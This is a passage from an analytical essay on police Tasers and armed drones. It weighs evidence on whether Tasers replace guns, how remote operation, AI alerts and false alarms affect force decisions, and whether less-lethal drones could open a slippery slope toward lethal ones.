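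Late in 2012, the department bought a new Taser model and required every Taser-certified officer to recertify. By then, Axon had added material to its training on health risks and officers' personal legal liability. Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers reduced total use of force by 14% in the years that followed, and they conclude that training appears to matter.

The table gives some reason for caution about that 14%. Patrol officers used about as much force after 2012 as they had before they got Tasers. The estimated reduction comes from comparing them with sergeants, whose use of force rose, and assuming that patrol officers' use would have risen similarly without Tasers. But the sergeants went through the same retraining, and their own Taser use nearly halved, so they were no longer a stable comparison group. Patrol officers clearly used less force than in their first years with Tasers,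 but it is harder to say whether they used less than they would have without them.

Gun use did not change significantly in either period. Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, re-examined the question and found a large increase in Taser use but no decrease in firearm use. This is the most important result for Smith's argument, but the estimates are imprecise because police shootings are rare. Based on the standard errors in the first paper, the estimate for the later period is compatible with anything from an 87% fall in patrol officers' gun use to a 23% rise. The estimate for the first period is compatible with anything from a fall of about 17% to a doubling. The Chicago studies therefore provide no evidence that Tasers replace guns, but they can't rule out that Tasers replace some gun use.

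Chicago officers generally had to report minor force only if someone was hurt or claimed to be, so the data omit many encounters in which a Taser might have replaced talking. The data also omit juveniles. The share of incidents in which an officer was hurt initially fell by about six percentage points from 32%, while the share in which a member of the public was hurt did not change.

### The City of London: more force, hardly any shocks

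A British trial can show whether a Taser changes how officers and the public behave toward each other, but little about whether Tasers replace guns, because most British police do not carry guns. From June 2016 to June 2017, the police force for London's financial district let researchers randomly choose 400 shifts that would include an officer with a Taser and 400 that would not. The officers dealt with 5,981 incidents.

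Ariel, Lawes and colleagues report in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019) that officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on Taser-free shifts. Their unarmed colleagues on the Taser shifts used force 19% more often, and the rate for the whole police force was 23% higher. These figures count handcuffing and restraint as force. According to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel worked, officers drew the Taser nine times in the year and fired it twice, so almost none of the extra force involved electric shocks.

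Ariel's explanation is the "weapons effect", a finding from laboratory psychology that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. On this account, suspects saw the Taser and became hostile, and officers responded with more force. Ariel noted that complaints and injuries to suspects did not rise, as evidence that the police did not start the hostility. The researchers suggested keeping the Taser out of sight.

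Part of the evidence for this explanation is that assaults on officers doubled, from three on the Taser-free shifts to six on the Taser shifts. But with only nine assaults, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if Tasers made no difference.

The more serious problem is that the researchers randomized shifts rather than officers. Friedman and colleagues note that if more aggressive officers signed up for Taser training first, their temperament could explain the extra force. Officers with Tasers do seem to differ from the rest. *Policing with (and without) Tasers* (2026), which uses a 2019 survey of police in England and Wales, found that they were concentrated in frontline roles.

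PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* reports that the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that dispatchers send Taser carriers to the more dangerous calls. That could explain why those officers used more force than others. It is a weaker explanation for the 23% rise across the whole police force, because sending the worst calls to particular officers changes who uses force without adding to the total. The Federation also said that in 85% of Taser incidents nationally, officers resolve the situation by aiming the weapon's red dot at the person, without firing. If so, the threat alone often works, and counting only shocks would miss much of the Taser's effect, good or bad.

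### Evidence from elsewhere in the United States

Alpert and Dunham drew their warning about lazy policing from a national study of Tasers. According to Ba and Grogger, only two studies before the Chicago study had counted how often police used force before and after getting Tasers. One, a national evaluation for the National Institute of Justice that Alpert co-wrote, recorded a sharp rise in monthly use-of-force incidents in Orlando after police there got Tasers and a fall in Austin, though it is unclear whether the Austin data counted incidents or officers. The other recorded 269 incidents for the Washington State Patrol in the year before Tasers and 469 in the year after. The researchers did not claim that Tasers caused these changes, and the comparisons don't show that they did, since crime or drug violence could have changed too.

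The most direct evidence that less-lethal weapons replace guns comes from a training exercise in Las Vegas. Researchers gave 32 officers their usual weapons and another 32 the same weapons plus a Taser. When faced with a potentially lethal attacker, 17 officers in the first group used their guns, compared with 7 in the second, a large and statistically significant difference. Nobody used a gun on milder resistance. But the officers knew that nobody could hurt them, and fear is much of what drives real shootings. Another study compared police agencies that adopted Tasers with agencies that had not and found no significant effect on gun use, but it included only about 100 firearm incidents, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

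Newer research examines what happens when Tasers become legally riskier to use. US appeals courts have set different standards for when a Taser shock counts as excessive force, and have changed them over time. *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (Monroe, Hatz and Eck, 2025) compares places where the courts became stricter with places where they did not. After stricter rulings, police shot and killed more people. If this happened because officers who hesitated to use a Taser used a gun instead, then Tasers had been replacing guns.

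This is probably supporters' best real-world evidence. It can be consistent with the Chicago findings, because a national count of fatal shootings can reveal an effect too small to see in one city. But there are only about a dozen regional appeals courts, so any other change in one court's territory around the time of a ruling could distort the result.

### Who gets shocked

Ba and Grogger found that Tasers had no significant effect on the share of Chicago patrol officers' use-of-force incidents that involved Black or Hispanic people. About 74% of incidents involved at least one Black person before the change and 75% afterward, in a city that is about a third Black. The Hispanic share stayed at 14 or 15%.

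Even if a group's share of force incidents holds steady, the number of incidents involving that group can rise. If the extra force in the first two and a half years followed the existing pattern, about three-quarters of the added incidents involved a Black person. The percentages also cover all types of force, so they don't show whether officers were quicker to use the Taser on some groups than others.

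The evidence on mental health is much thinner. The Chicago study did not examine it, and the London trial and Las Vegas exercise were not designed to. The Reuters finding on higher-risk groups doesn't help, because it concerns who died, not whom police shock. Friedman and colleagues cite reports of officers using Tasers on young children, people in handcuffs and people who had resisted only verbally. Such cases add to the use of force almost by definition, since no officer could have justified using a gun.

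Any added use of force may fall disproportionately on people in a mental health crisis. In Ba and Grogger's model, officers are tempted to use the Taser because it is faster than persuasion, and persuasion is slowest with someone too frightened or confused to follow orders. The disproportionate effect is an inference from the model and would need to be tested.

### How much replacement is enough

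An illustrative calculation shows how much replacement it would take to make up for added use. Suppose a police shooting kills half the time and a less-lethal use kills once in 1,000. Replacing one shooting then prevents 0.5 deaths and causes 0.001, a net saving of 0.499. Each added use costs 0.001. So one replaced shooting offsets the expected deaths from

(0.5 − 0.001) ÷ 0.001 = 499, or about 500, added uses.

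Real rates change the number a good deal. Estimates for Tasers run from one death in 400 uses to one in 9,500. The assumed death rate for guns may be too high. In Chicago, only 58% of firearm incidents injured the person, presumably because many shots missed. If a fifth of the injured died (the low end of the Red Cross surgeon's range for combat wounds), about 12% of firearm incidents would be fatal.

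| Risk that one less-lethal use kills | Added uses offset if half of shootings kill | Added uses offset if 12% of shootings kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (official ceiling for Tasers) | 199 | 47 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the example) | 499 | 119 |
| 1 in 2,000 (any death after a shock) | 999 | 239 |
| 1 in 9,500 (deaths linked to the Taser) | 4,749 | 1,139 |

Even the least favorable combination allows 47 added uses for every shooting replaced. In Chicago, patrol officers' Taser incidents rose by about 0.52 per 100 officers per month. If that entire increase was added use and one in 2,000 of those uses killed someone, a 1% to 4% fall in gun use would have offset the deaths. The Chicago study, the best American study of the question, could not have detected a fall that small because its margin of error on gun use was more than ten times as large. It therefore cannot settle whether Tasers save lives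 overall.

National figures support the same conclusion. Reuters found 49 deaths after Taser shocks in 2018, while American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. If Tasers prevent even one fatal shooting for every 20 that still happen, they save at least as many people as die after shocks. The Las Vegas exercise and the court rulings make that believable but don't prove it. On deaths alone, American supporters may well be right, even if most Taser use adds to the use of force.

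The same calculation gives a different result where police rarely shoot anyone. Friedman and colleagues report three police killings in a recent year for England and Wales and 11 for Germany. If one Taser shock in 2,000 is fatal, 6,000 additional shocks would be expected to kill three people, which would cancel out the benefit of preventing all three killings in England and Wales. Smith argues that a good enough Taser would keep unarmed forces from feeling that they need guns, and told Brownfeld that these forces are the "alpha patient", the place to start. But that would mean keeping police from adopting guns rather than replacing guns they already carry, and none of these studies tested it.

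Counting injuries strengthens the critics' case. In the Chicago data, 37% of Taser incidents injured the person, so one replaced shooting does not offset even one added use. But this comparison overstates the Taser's relative harm because it counts a bruise the same as a bullet wound. A stricter comparison counts only serious harm and assumes that every gunshot injury is serious. One replaced shooting then offsets about four added uses if 11% of Taser incidents put someone in the hospital or kill them, as Petersen's police records suggest, and about 230 if Bozeman's rate of 0.25% is right. Whether replacing some shootings justifies the added Taser uses therefore depends on how injuries are counted.

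Pain is easier to assess because nearly everyone who gets the full shock suffers badly for at least five seconds. A policy that replaced one shooting and added 499 uses could leave the number of deaths unchanged while subjecting almost 500 more people to that pain. An officer could have talked many of them down, and if Chicago is any guide, they would not be representative of the city's population. People may reasonably disagree about whether saving a life justifies this harm.

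The calculation also assumes that the choice of weapon affects only the encounter itself. If Taser drones make it easier for police to get drones with guns, the calculation should also count the people those armed drones kill, but none of the rates in the table includes them.

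## What changes when a machine delivers the force

The evidence on whether Tasers add to the use of force comes from weapons in officers' hands. The critics' second premise is that people will use such a weapon even more readily when a machine carries it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Related research has studied drone pilots, police simulators, people taking advice from software and students who thought they were crushing ladybugs. It gives only weak support to the idea that distance makes people more willing to hurt someone. There is better evidence that a wrong alert leads police to shoot the wrong person, which matters here because a drone that waits for an alarm depends on alerts.

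### Distance

In 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, EFF policy analyst Matthew Guariglia argues that officers already use force too easily on people standing in front of them, and that doing so would become much easier "if they can deploy force by pressing a button".

Legally, distance should have the opposite effect. American courts ask whether an officer's use of deadly force was reasonable, which often depends on how little time the officer had. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues had officers face a suspect whose gun pointed down. An officer who waits for the gun to come up may not get to fire first. A remote operator is not in that danger, and would have to justify deadly force by the danger to someone else.

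Critics worry that distance also removes an operator's reluctance. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* traces the idea to the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who tied moral inhibitions to physical closeness, and to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who applied it to drone pilots. Coeckelbergh argues that soldiers in close combat can see that their opponents are people like themselves. Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s offer some support. People told to hurt a victim obeyed less when the victim was physically closer, according to *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*.

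*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, in which about 200 students believed they were trying out a machine that crushed ladybugs. The switch only worked a noisemaker. Half the students sat two feet from the machine, and half watched it over video from another room. Everyone had to kill at least two ladybugs and could continue to a maximum of ten. The remote students felt less bad, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion against 5.91 for the others. They killed slightly more beyond the minimum, 4.96 against 4.37, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with the same setup, remote participants killed significantly more but showed no significant difference in emotion. Both experiments weakly support the critics.

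Police sometimes use force because they are frightened or angry, and distance should dull those feelings as well as sympathy. The ladybug experiments could only detect the loss of sympathy, because a ladybug does not frighten or anger people the way someone can by swearing at them or reaching into a pocket.

Studies of military drone operators are also inconclusive. In one US Air Force study, 4% of operators screened positive for a high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 12 to 17% for veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. Killing from far away may distress people less, but those veterans had also been in danger themselves, which could explain the difference. Katz and colleagues note that an operator who watches someone for a long time may get to know that person's routines and relationships, which could make killing harder. The operator of a police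 drone that reaches a stranger within minutes has no time to learn these things.

Most of this research concerns killing. Someone unwilling to kill by remote control might still be willing to use pepper spray that way, so the effect on less-lethal force could be larger or smaller.

### Buying time

Supporters reply that distance gives police time to calm things down, which is close to what police already mean by de-escalation. One police chiefs' association, in a definition collected by the Niskanen Center (2026), includes reducing "the immediacy of the threat" to gain time and options.

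Some of the best evidence that this works comes from Louisville, Kentucky, where the police department trained 1,049 officers in 2019 to pause when they safely could and to keep enough distance to react. The patrol divisions took the course in random order, so researchers could compare trained officers with those not yet trained. According to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's database of program evaluations, the training reduced use of force by about 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The course also taught communication and how to recognize someone in crisis, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from time and distance.

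Drones can also give police more time to assess a situation. Government Technology's *Drone Cops* describes a case in Chula Vista, California, where police sent a drone to a report of a man waving a gun outside a taco restaurant. The operator zoomed in and saw him light a cigarette with it, so officers knew before they approached that it was a novelty lighter.

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, ran the first randomized trial of drones as first responders, in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* reports that drones arrived in a median of 4.6 minutes, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. In 19.5% of the 652 deployments, the pilot decided that nobody needed to go in person. Officers can't use force at calls they don't attend, but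 force may have been unlikely at these calls anyway.

Mourtgos thinks the early view could reduce force, and Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* makes the same argument, but the early results don't cover force. A San Francisco trial in AEA RCT Registry's *Trial Phoenix* is unlikely to settle whether the early view reduces force, because it studies service on lower-priority calls.

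These drones help by watching, which doesn't require a weapon. The school drones are supposed to gain time by using force. Facilities Dive reports that Bill King, a co-founder of Campus Guardian Angel, said the company wants to "buy the time" a person needs to reach the scene. The company aims to respond within five seconds of an alarm, reach the shooter in 15 and disable or at least hamper them within 60. That may be sensible when someone is shooting children, but it means using force sooner. The evidence from Louisville and Chula Vista applies much better to a standoff, where a drone could watch an armed person while officers stay back and talk.

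### One crew for many sites

King said that four teams could protect every school in Texas, because he could find no record of the state having close to four attacks at once. Each team has 11 people, four of them pilots, so 44 people would cover the state. According to Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*, the service costs $4 per student per month, and a box of six drones costs $15,000. A school with 1,000 students would pay $48,000 a year for the service if the company also charges for the summer, which is probably less than a full-time armed officer costs. The operation was still small in May 2026, when Education Week (2026) reported that the response crew included five pilots.

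Police camera drones are further along. *Drone as First Responder*, a slide deck from the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department, lists 16 pilots, ten of them civilians, and 38 remote drones at 12 docks covering about 130 square miles. In September 2025 the department got federal permission for one pilot to oversee four drones at once. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, by Player and Stoltz of Skydio, reports that twelve more public safety agencies have since received similar approvals. It describes the pilot's job as less "hands-on flight control" and more "orchestration". The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), issued to Skydio, likewise allows one pilot to operate more than one drone.

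Cheap drone coverage could increase the total amount of force even if each operator is more restrained than an officer on the street. Las Vegas recorded 729 drone missions in 2024 and 8,874 in 2025, about 12 times as many. If those drones had carried Tasers and operators had become 90% less likely to fire on each mission, the number of shocks would still have risen by about a fifth. This overstates the problem somewhat, since officers with Tasers would have gone to many of those calls anyway. But a drone stationed at a school is there every day, including at schools that would never have hired an armed guard.

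Using force remotely can also move danger from officers to other people. In Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, Meehan of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that police agencies seeking exemptions from drone rules often "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders. Meehan was talking about flight safety, but a missed shot from a remotely operated machine would also endanger bystanders while the officer stayed at a distance.

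### What the camera misses

Whether someone is armed depends on what is in their hands. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71% as the encounter went on. A drone with a zoom lens may show the hands better than a frightened officer can see them, as one did in Chula Vista, but it may not show them at all from directly overhead or in a crowded hallway.

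Montgomery County's drones don't record audio, though pilots can phone the caller for more information. The school drones have two-way communication, but EFF points out that the demonstrations leave it unclear whether pilots can see what is behind the drone. A shooter who fires at the drone could hit students running away behind it.

Software doesn't yet fill these gaps reliably. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four AI systems on 27 British police body-camera recordings. Each system had to list events such as handcuffing or Taser use and transcribe who said what. The system that did best on most measures reported events without support in the footage 13.6% of the time and attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The recordings overrepresent severe, high-profile incidents, so the error rates may not hold for ordinary police work. A drone would also have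 to interpret events as they happened, often from farther away.

The bigger difference may come after the shot, because a drone can't handcuff anyone. A Taser shock gives officers about five seconds to get control of someone. Unless officers are close by, the drone's operator has to shock the person again or let them get up. Doctors worry most about long and repeated shocks, so a Taser may be more dangerous on a drone than in an officer's hand, even if it delivers the same current.

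Nobody is there to help someone who is hurt in a fall, either. If patrol cars trailed the drone by as much as Montgomery County's medians suggest, an injured person could wait almost eight minutes for an officer. Surrender is also harder. A shooter hears the order to surrender through the school drones, but the pilot has to notice that the person has complied, and nobody is present to take the gun.

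### Approving instead of deciding

Once software proposes a target, the operator's task changes from looking for a threat to accepting or rejecting the proposal. Las Vegas already has a mild version of this, in which alerts from gunshot detectors go straight to drone pilots and put a marker on their map.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to such advice in a simulated drone war. Participants saw a rapid series of images labeled as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label for one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. In those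 cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

Participants deferred heavily to a machine whose advice was effectively random. Trusting a second opinion wasn't foolish, though, because the task was hard by design and participants never learned whether they had been right. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested advice from both a human analyst and an AI. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers about as often for the human analyst as for the AI, so the problem may lie with advice in general.

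On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates are an estimated 8% and 18%, based on the researchers' model. These are still hard to compare with Holbrook's figures, because Holbrook's cover only disagreements, while Kahn's seem to include trials where the AI repeated a mistake the person had already made. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Judging by the number of trials, this seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

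The gap between cadets and the public remains after adjusting for how well people did in practice rounds, so military training may help. Other research suggests that deference isn't inevitable. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. In another study, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant mentioned blindly following a robot's advice, though few people would say they do this.

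The study that transfers best to policing tested the effect of dispatch information, not AI. Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, gave more than 300 working officers laser guns and played them a dispatch call about a possible trespasser. They then faced a man on a video screen who quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. According to *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), 28% of officers shot him when the dispatcher had said nothing about what he was holding. That rose to 62% when the dispatcher had added that he appeared to be holding a gun, and fell to 6% when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be talking on a phone.

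An alert could prevent many mistaken shootings or cause them, depending on whether it is accurate. A remote operator isn't in danger and might wait longer than Taylor's officers did. But Taylor found that officers interpreted an ambiguous movement to fit what they had heard, rather than simply erring on the side of their own safety, and Taylor's remedy was more time. Removing the danger without adding time may therefore help less than supporters hope. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* similarly argues that fighter pilots might overlook a civilian aircraft on an AI's target list in the rush of combat.

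Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. A school drone that is supposed to reach a shooter in 15 seconds leaves little time for them.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

School shootings are so rare that even a very good detector's alarms would mostly be false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 schools, each open 180 days a year, have armed drones that launch whenever software detects an attacker. If the software raises one false alarm per 10,000 school-days and detects 90% of 50 real attacks a year, the drones would launch 1,800 times a year on false alarms and 45 times on real attacks.

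100,000 × 180 = 18 million school-days

18 million ÷ 10,000 = 1,800 false launches

50 × 0.9 = 45 real launches

45 ÷ (1,800 + 45) = 2.4%

About 40 of every 41 launches would find no attacker, even with a decent detector that gave a single school a false alarm only about once every 56 years. Detecting more real attacks would barely help, since catching all 50 would raise the share of launches that find an attacker to only 2.7%. Making empty launches much less common would require a lower false-alarm rate.

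A human check could help a great deal, depending on the operator. Suppose a careful operator approves 95% of real launches and 5% of false ones, while a deferential operator approves every real launch and 62% of false ones. The 62% is the rate at which officers in Taylor's study shot the man with the phone after a false report of a gun. It is only a rough stand-in, because refusing a launch may be easier than holding fire.

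| False-alarm rate | False launches a year, no check | Launches that meet an attacker, no check | With a deferential check | With a careful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 school-days | 18,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 per 10,000 | 1,800 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 32% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 180 | 20% | 29% | 83% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 | 18 | 71% | 80% | 98% |

In the original example, the careful operator cuts false launches from 1,800 to 90 a year but also fails to send a drone to about two real attacks. The deferential operator still makes more than 1,100 false launches.

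If a drone launches on a false alarm, a pilot can still look around and hold fire. People fly the school drones now, and a commander decides whether to engage. But the pilots would still have to deal with mistaken alarms and hoaxes, and a hoaxer who called in threats to ten Texas schools at once would overwhelm four teams. A pilot might also find someone with a gun during a false alarm, such as a police officer responding to it.

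The 95% is probably optimistic if the operator sees only the feed the detector used. A phone that software classifies as a gun on a blurry feed may also look like a gun to a person watching it. The operator in Chula Vista caught the mistake with a zoom lens and enough time to watch until the man lit his cigarette.

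## How accepting one kind of armed machine could lead to accepting another

The critics' third premise is that acceptance, technology and legal permission carry over from less-lethal machines to lethal ones. This is a slippery slope argument. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that some such arguments are sound, though people often dismiss them as fallacies, and that whoever makes one should explain how one step would lead to the next.

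### What a slippery slope argument has to show

Volokh calls something a slippery slope when decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that others will later make decision B, which that person opposes. This can happen even if B doesn't follow logically from A and remains unlikely.

Even if anyone can tell a drone with pepper gel from a drone with a gun, the people who decide whether to allow the gun may not be the people who accepted the pepper gel, and they may draw the line somewhere else. But it is a fallacy to assume that they will just because the two drones are similar.

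A slippery slope from one policy, A, to another, B, would be unlikely if voters were fully rational and had unlimited time and simple preferences, because a B that was unpopular before A would still be unpopular after it. A critic of A therefore has to name something that A changes, such as how much B costs, what people believe, or who has political power. This test is demanding. Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both because registration would make confiscation easier to carry out.

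EFF warned in 2026 that school drones help normalize armed drones in policing. Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programs in Georgia and Florida for that fall, only a few years after a public backlash led Axon to pause its Taser drone for schools. EFF also noted that Skydio supplies entire fleets to police departments, and that military technology such as surveillance balloons tends to end up being used in the United States. EFF did not explain how pepper gel in a school would lead a police department to put guns on its drones, but it could happen through several of Volokh's mechanisms.

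### An armed drone is mostly a drone

Volokh's main example of a falling price is a plan for street cameras, with invented numbers. In it, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or stored footage, and 60% want cameras with both. Of the people who like cameras, 30% think the system costs too much. A proposal needs about 55% of the vote to pass.

| Proposal | Who votes for it | Result |
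|---|---|---|
| Cameras with face recognition, starting from nothing | 70% of the 60% | 42%, fails |
| Cameras alone, starting from nothing | 70% of the 20% and 70% of the 60% | 56%, passes |
| Face recognition, once the cameras are up | All of the 60% | 60%, passes |

Between these votes, the city pays for the cameras, so the people who objected only to the price stop objecting, though nobody's view of surveillance has changed. By voting for the cameras, people who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

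Police drones fit this pattern well. Whatever weapon a drone carries, it has to find and follow a person, hold steady enough to aim, and return to a dock to recharge. It also needs a radio link, a trained pilot and federal permission to fly. Las Vegas already has much of this for its camera drones. Nearly all of it stays the same if the weapon changes, and SIG Sauer offers both a Taser and guns for the same quadcopter.

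Methods for aiming a Taser carry over less completely to a gun. A Taser's darts spread as they fly, so from 21 feet the drone has to hit a person with two darts that are three feet apart. A gun needs only one hit, but its recoil pushes the drone backward, and a bullet that misses is dangerous much farther away. Still, software that keeps a moving person in the center of the picture helps with both weapons, and the Army's drones have fired rifles and shotguns, so engineers can evidently manage the recoil.

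Most of this also applies to unarmed drones, which is a problem for critics. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot, a machine that nobody had bought as a weapon. If falling cost leads to lethal drones, buying camera drones was the big step, and adding pepper gel is a small one. EFF seems to recognize this, since it wants rules that stop multi-purpose drones and robots from causing harm, as well as a halt to buying armed ones.

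Unlike cameras, less-lethal weapons give officials practice in using force remotely. Volokh counts a new program's mistakes as part of its cost, and a modest version lets officials make those mistakes early. A police department that already knows how to authorize, train for and investigate remote shots would face fewer unknowns when deciding whether to arm a machine with a gun.

A lower price also affects only people who already want the more extreme option. In the camera example, 60% of voters wanted face recognition from the start. Lethal autonomy has far less support. In polling published by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Cheaper technology alone wouldn't win a public vote for lethal autonomy. But police departments seldom hold public votes on equipment, and a chief may want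 something that most residents don't.

### Whether familiarity changes minds

People without time to study a question often treat the law as evidence of what is right. Volokh's example is someone who knows nothing about peyote but assumes it is dangerous because Congress banned it. Similarly, a parent might assume that a school board wouldn't have allowed armed drones unless experts had found them safe, and might then be less worried when the police ask for some.

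Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm views, the subject seems technical, and they trust the institution that made the decision. But many people have firm views on lethal autonomy. In an early survey of 1,000 Americans, described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and nearly 40% opposed them strongly. Trust is also low. ITIF reported that when Americans were asked whom they trust most on AI decisions, only 22% chose an independent review board, the most common answer, and 14% chose the military. Opinion about a remotely operated police drone may be easier to shift, because fewer people have thought about it.

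Familiarity could also change which option looks moderate. Volokh describes an experiment in which half the participants preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one. When the researchers added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than 2.5 to 1. Today, a police drone with a gun looks extreme next to a drone with pepper gel or no weapon. Once pepper gel is routine and a company offers a drone that fires by itself, a drone with a gun and a human pilot becomes the middle option.

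People may also draw the wrong lesson from experience. In the earlier invented example of 50 attacks a year across 100,000 schools, the average school would be attacked once every 2,000 years. Almost every school that bought drones would have no attacks, just as it would have without them, and some people would credit the drones.

Surveys show that people distinguish between armed and unarmed machines. In a 2013 Monmouth University Poll, 62% of Americans supported using drones to control illegal immigration at the border, but only 44% supported armed drones on border patrol. The poll is old, but it is one of the few on armed drones in law enforcement, since most later research concerns war.

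The largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covered 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. Three were non-lethal, such as analyzing satellite images. The others were picking possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

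The survey also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was whether a person thought AI in general was good for society, which is some evidence for the critics' view. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that everyday experience of AI probably shapes what people think of its military uses. If people's views of chatbots can affect their views of weapons, their views of pepper-spray drones plausibly could too. But a survey taken at one moment can't show that one view affects another, because some people may just like new technology in general. None of the non-lethal uses in the survey was a weapon against people. The closest was a drone that disrupts enemy communications.

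Experiments show that public support for lethal autonomous weapons can change substantially depending on how the weapons are described. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 US experiment in which 41% of people supported autonomous weapons when they were presented as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they were presented as more effective and protecting American soldiers. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 US citizens, compared worries about accidents, about who would be responsible, and about the indignity of being killed by a machine, and found that the risk of accidents affected opinion most. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target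 changed support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

These results suggest one way that less-lethal drones could make lethal ones more acceptable. If people fear accidents most, then years of school drones operating without a serious accident might reassure them about armed drones in general. This is an inference, because the experiments varied the descriptions of lethal weapons and did not give anyone experience of less-lethal ones. No published experiment appears to test whether exposure to less-lethal machines makes people more willing to accept lethal ones.

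### What courts and councils take from earlier decisions

In law and public policy, an action usually needs a justification. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes in law, argues that these slopes therefore involve arguments as well as actions. People accept a reason for doing one thing and then find that it also supports doing another.

One possible justification for the school drone is that a machine can reach an attacker sooner than the police can, without risking an officer's life. That reason would support a gun just as well as pepper gel. Another is that pepper gel is unlikely to kill anyone, which would not support a gun. Whether accepting this drone leads people to accept one with a gun depends largely on which reason they remember.

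Volokh shows how people can forget a reason that limited an earlier decision. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court let police obtain, without a warrant, a list of the numbers someone had dialed. It reasoned that the numbers reveal little about a conversation, that callers know the phone company records them, and that callers hand them over voluntarily. More than 20 years later, people cited the case in a debate about tracking Internet use, but they had mostly forgotten the point about callers knowing of the records, the one reason that didn't fit the Internet.

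Suppose a court approves police firing pepper gel from a drone at a school shooter because children were in immediate danger, the gel rarely kills, and a human pilot decided to fire. Of these reasons, only the low risk of death rules out arming the drone with a gun, and only the pilot's role rules out letting software decide when to fire. A police lawyer who remembers the ruling as "police may use force by drone" would miss both limits.

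Legislation can influence judges too. In one case about a death at sea, the Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that every state already allowed wrongful-death lawsuits. If most states allowed less-lethal police drones, a police department could argue that armed drones had become an ordinary police tool. But if the same laws banned guns on drones, the department's opponents would have the better argument.

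Cities also look to one another's policies. On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force in extreme situations, then reversed itself a week later. According to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022), Supervisor Gordon Mar had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities. In *Controversy Over Police Robots in San Francisco, and More* (2022), the police research group PERF objected that headlines describing the first vote as approving killer robots distorted what had happened. A new state law required local approval before police could acquire or use military equipment, so the city had to put a policy in writing. Mar's worry still makes sense, since a written permission is much easier for another city to copy than an unwritten practice.

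### Who would want the next step

A decision can also create a group that would profit from going further. Volokh imagines Congress legalizing marijuana but banning advertising for it. A large legal industry then grows, with the money and motive to lobby against the ban.

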